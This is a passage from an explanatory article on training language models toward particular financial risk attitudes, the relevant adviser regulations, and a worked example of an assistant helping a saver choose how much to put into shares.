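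Training also almost removed the model's preference for one label when two portfolios were identical. However, the version trained toward a risk-averse target became more sensitive to an irrelevant third portfolio than the original model was. The model always answered with a single letter, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trained attitude would persist when the model reasons at length or discusses someone's savings with them.

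Wang and colleagues trained six small models towards six utility formulas, including r = 1, r = 0.71 and a strongly risk-seeking r = −5. They used direct preference optimization, which shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to favour one of each pair. On new gambles, the models made the target choice 85% to 98% of the time. The targets included some randomness, so even the formulas predicted only 94% to 99.9% of the choices. On a questionnaire about risks in several areas of life, the trained models' answers changed mostly on money and much less on health, ethics or recreation. That may be an advantage, because a user who takes risks with her savings may not want to take them with her health.

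Training can also fit a model closely to the wrong risk attitudes. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) tried to match two small models to the attitudes of 400 invented people. They used a language model's guess as each person's attitude, and the two models they tested had classified at least 90% of the women as risk-averse but at most a quarter of the men as risk-averse. They then trained the models to prefer statements that fitted the guess, such as a remark about the thrill of risky bets for someone labelled risk-seeking, which teaches a model to act on its stereotypes more consistently.

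The training had little effect on gambles over gains. For losses, the trained Llama model moved in the intended direction but stayed far from human behaviour. When it played people described as cautious about both gains and losses, training raised its loss aversion from 0.32 to 0.55, compared with an average of about 2 among students in the INTRA survey. In the published version, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) claim an improvement only for the measures of behaviour towards losses.

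In *Comparing Risk Preferences and Loss Aversion in Humans and AI*, Iwamoto, Ishihara and Ida (2025) surveyed 4,838 people across Japan and had a model answer as people with the same demographic traits. The model resembled the respondents when choosing between gains but took more risks to avoid losses, and its choices varied more with gender, age and income. Training it on the respondents' choices brought the distribution of its answers closer to theirs, especially for losses. A closer match to the overall distribution doesn't show that the model predicts any one person's choices better. A developer would also need similar data from every other country it serves.

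Later training can change the risk attitude that a developer has set. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* reports that training a model on positive or negative text changes how much risk it takes, even if the text has nothing to do with finance. A developer would therefore have to measure the attitude again after every update.

Training a model to match a precise risk attitude is easier than measuring an individual user's attitude. Buchanan and Foster came within about 1% of their risk-averse target, but nobody can measure a user's attitude nearly that accurately with one question. Training a separate model for each user would mostly reproduce the noise in their answers. Precise training makes more sense for a company that has chosen one attitude for a particular product, or for a developer that wants to offer a few versions.

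### What the law and the developers require

Financial advisers have faced the same problem for decades, and the law requires them to find out the client's attitude to risk. Under the EU's MiFID II directive, a firm that gives investment advice must ask about the client's knowledge and experience, finances, ability to bear losses, goals and risk tolerance. If it can't get this information, it must not recommend anything. In the United States, Regulation Best Interest has required brokers since 2020 to have good reason to believe that a recommendation is in the customer's best interest, given a profile that includes age, finances, time horizon, need for cash and risk tolerance.

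The EU rule is stricter than any default an assistant might use, since an adviser who doesn't know a client's risk tolerance can't assume one. This protects clients from unsuitable products, but it doesn't help a saver who gets no advice and leaves everything in the bank for thirty years.

No regulator appears to have applied these rules to a general assistant. Regulation Best Interest covers brokers, and offering a chatbot doesn't make a company a broker. Under EU law, investment advice means a personal recommendation about particular financial instruments, such as a named fund. "Put 60% into shares" would usually fall outside that definition even if a human adviser said it. The rules still bind a bank that builds an advice service on a language model. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that such services should also report how much their advice would change if the client answered the risk question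 again, though they don't claim current law requires it.

AI companies' published rules touch on this question but don't settle it. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to lean towards asking for clarification when a request is significantly unclear. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asked the model to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, including legal choices that endanger only themselves, and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app have dealt mainly with harmful content.

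None of these documents specifies what risk attitude a model should assume when the user hasn't stated one. Respect for autonomy is a good reason to follow an attitude the user has stated, but it doesn't help a model advise someone who hasn't stated one on how much of her savings to put into shares.

### Advising a saver whose country is unknown

Suppose a user writes in English that she has a year's wages in a savings account and asks whether to move the money into shares. Nothing in the message shows where she lives. A good assistant would ask her three things before recommending anything:

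- When might she need the money, and what would she live on if she lost her job?
- Which country does she live in? The assistant should explain that it's asking because of taxes, inflation and the safety of banks.
- Which loss could she sit through without selling: 14%, 32% or 44%? These are the largest past losses on Schwab's three portfolios, which hold 30%, 60% and 80% in shares.

She replies that she can leave most of the money alone for ten years and could live with her parents if she lost her job. She chooses the 44% loss and doesn't mention her country. But earlier in the conversation, she said she once sold a fund in a panic after it fell 10%. The assistant points this out and asks whether she meant 44%. She says she hadn't pictured losing that much and changes her answer to 32%.

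The assistant can now suggest keeping three months' wages in the bank and putting 60% of the other nine, or about five and a half months' wages, into a broad, low-fee share fund. If shares fell by half, she would lose a little under three months' wages. Because these amounts are all in months of wages, the assistant doesn't need to know her currency.

The assistant should also tell her it has assumed that prices in her country are fairly stable, that her bank is safe and that she can buy such a fund without high fees or taxes. It should explain how much its suggestion depends on her own answer. By the same reasoning, it would have suggested putting about seven months' wages into shares with her original choice of 44%, and under three months' wages with 14%. It should also say that it isn't a licensed adviser.

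If she had skipped the question about losses, the assistant could have used a moderately cautious default and told her so. It could also have suggested investing one month's wages at a time, so she could stop if the first fall in value bothered her more than she expected. It shouldn't have changed the amount because it guessed from her spelling that she was from Lagos or from her name that she was a woman.
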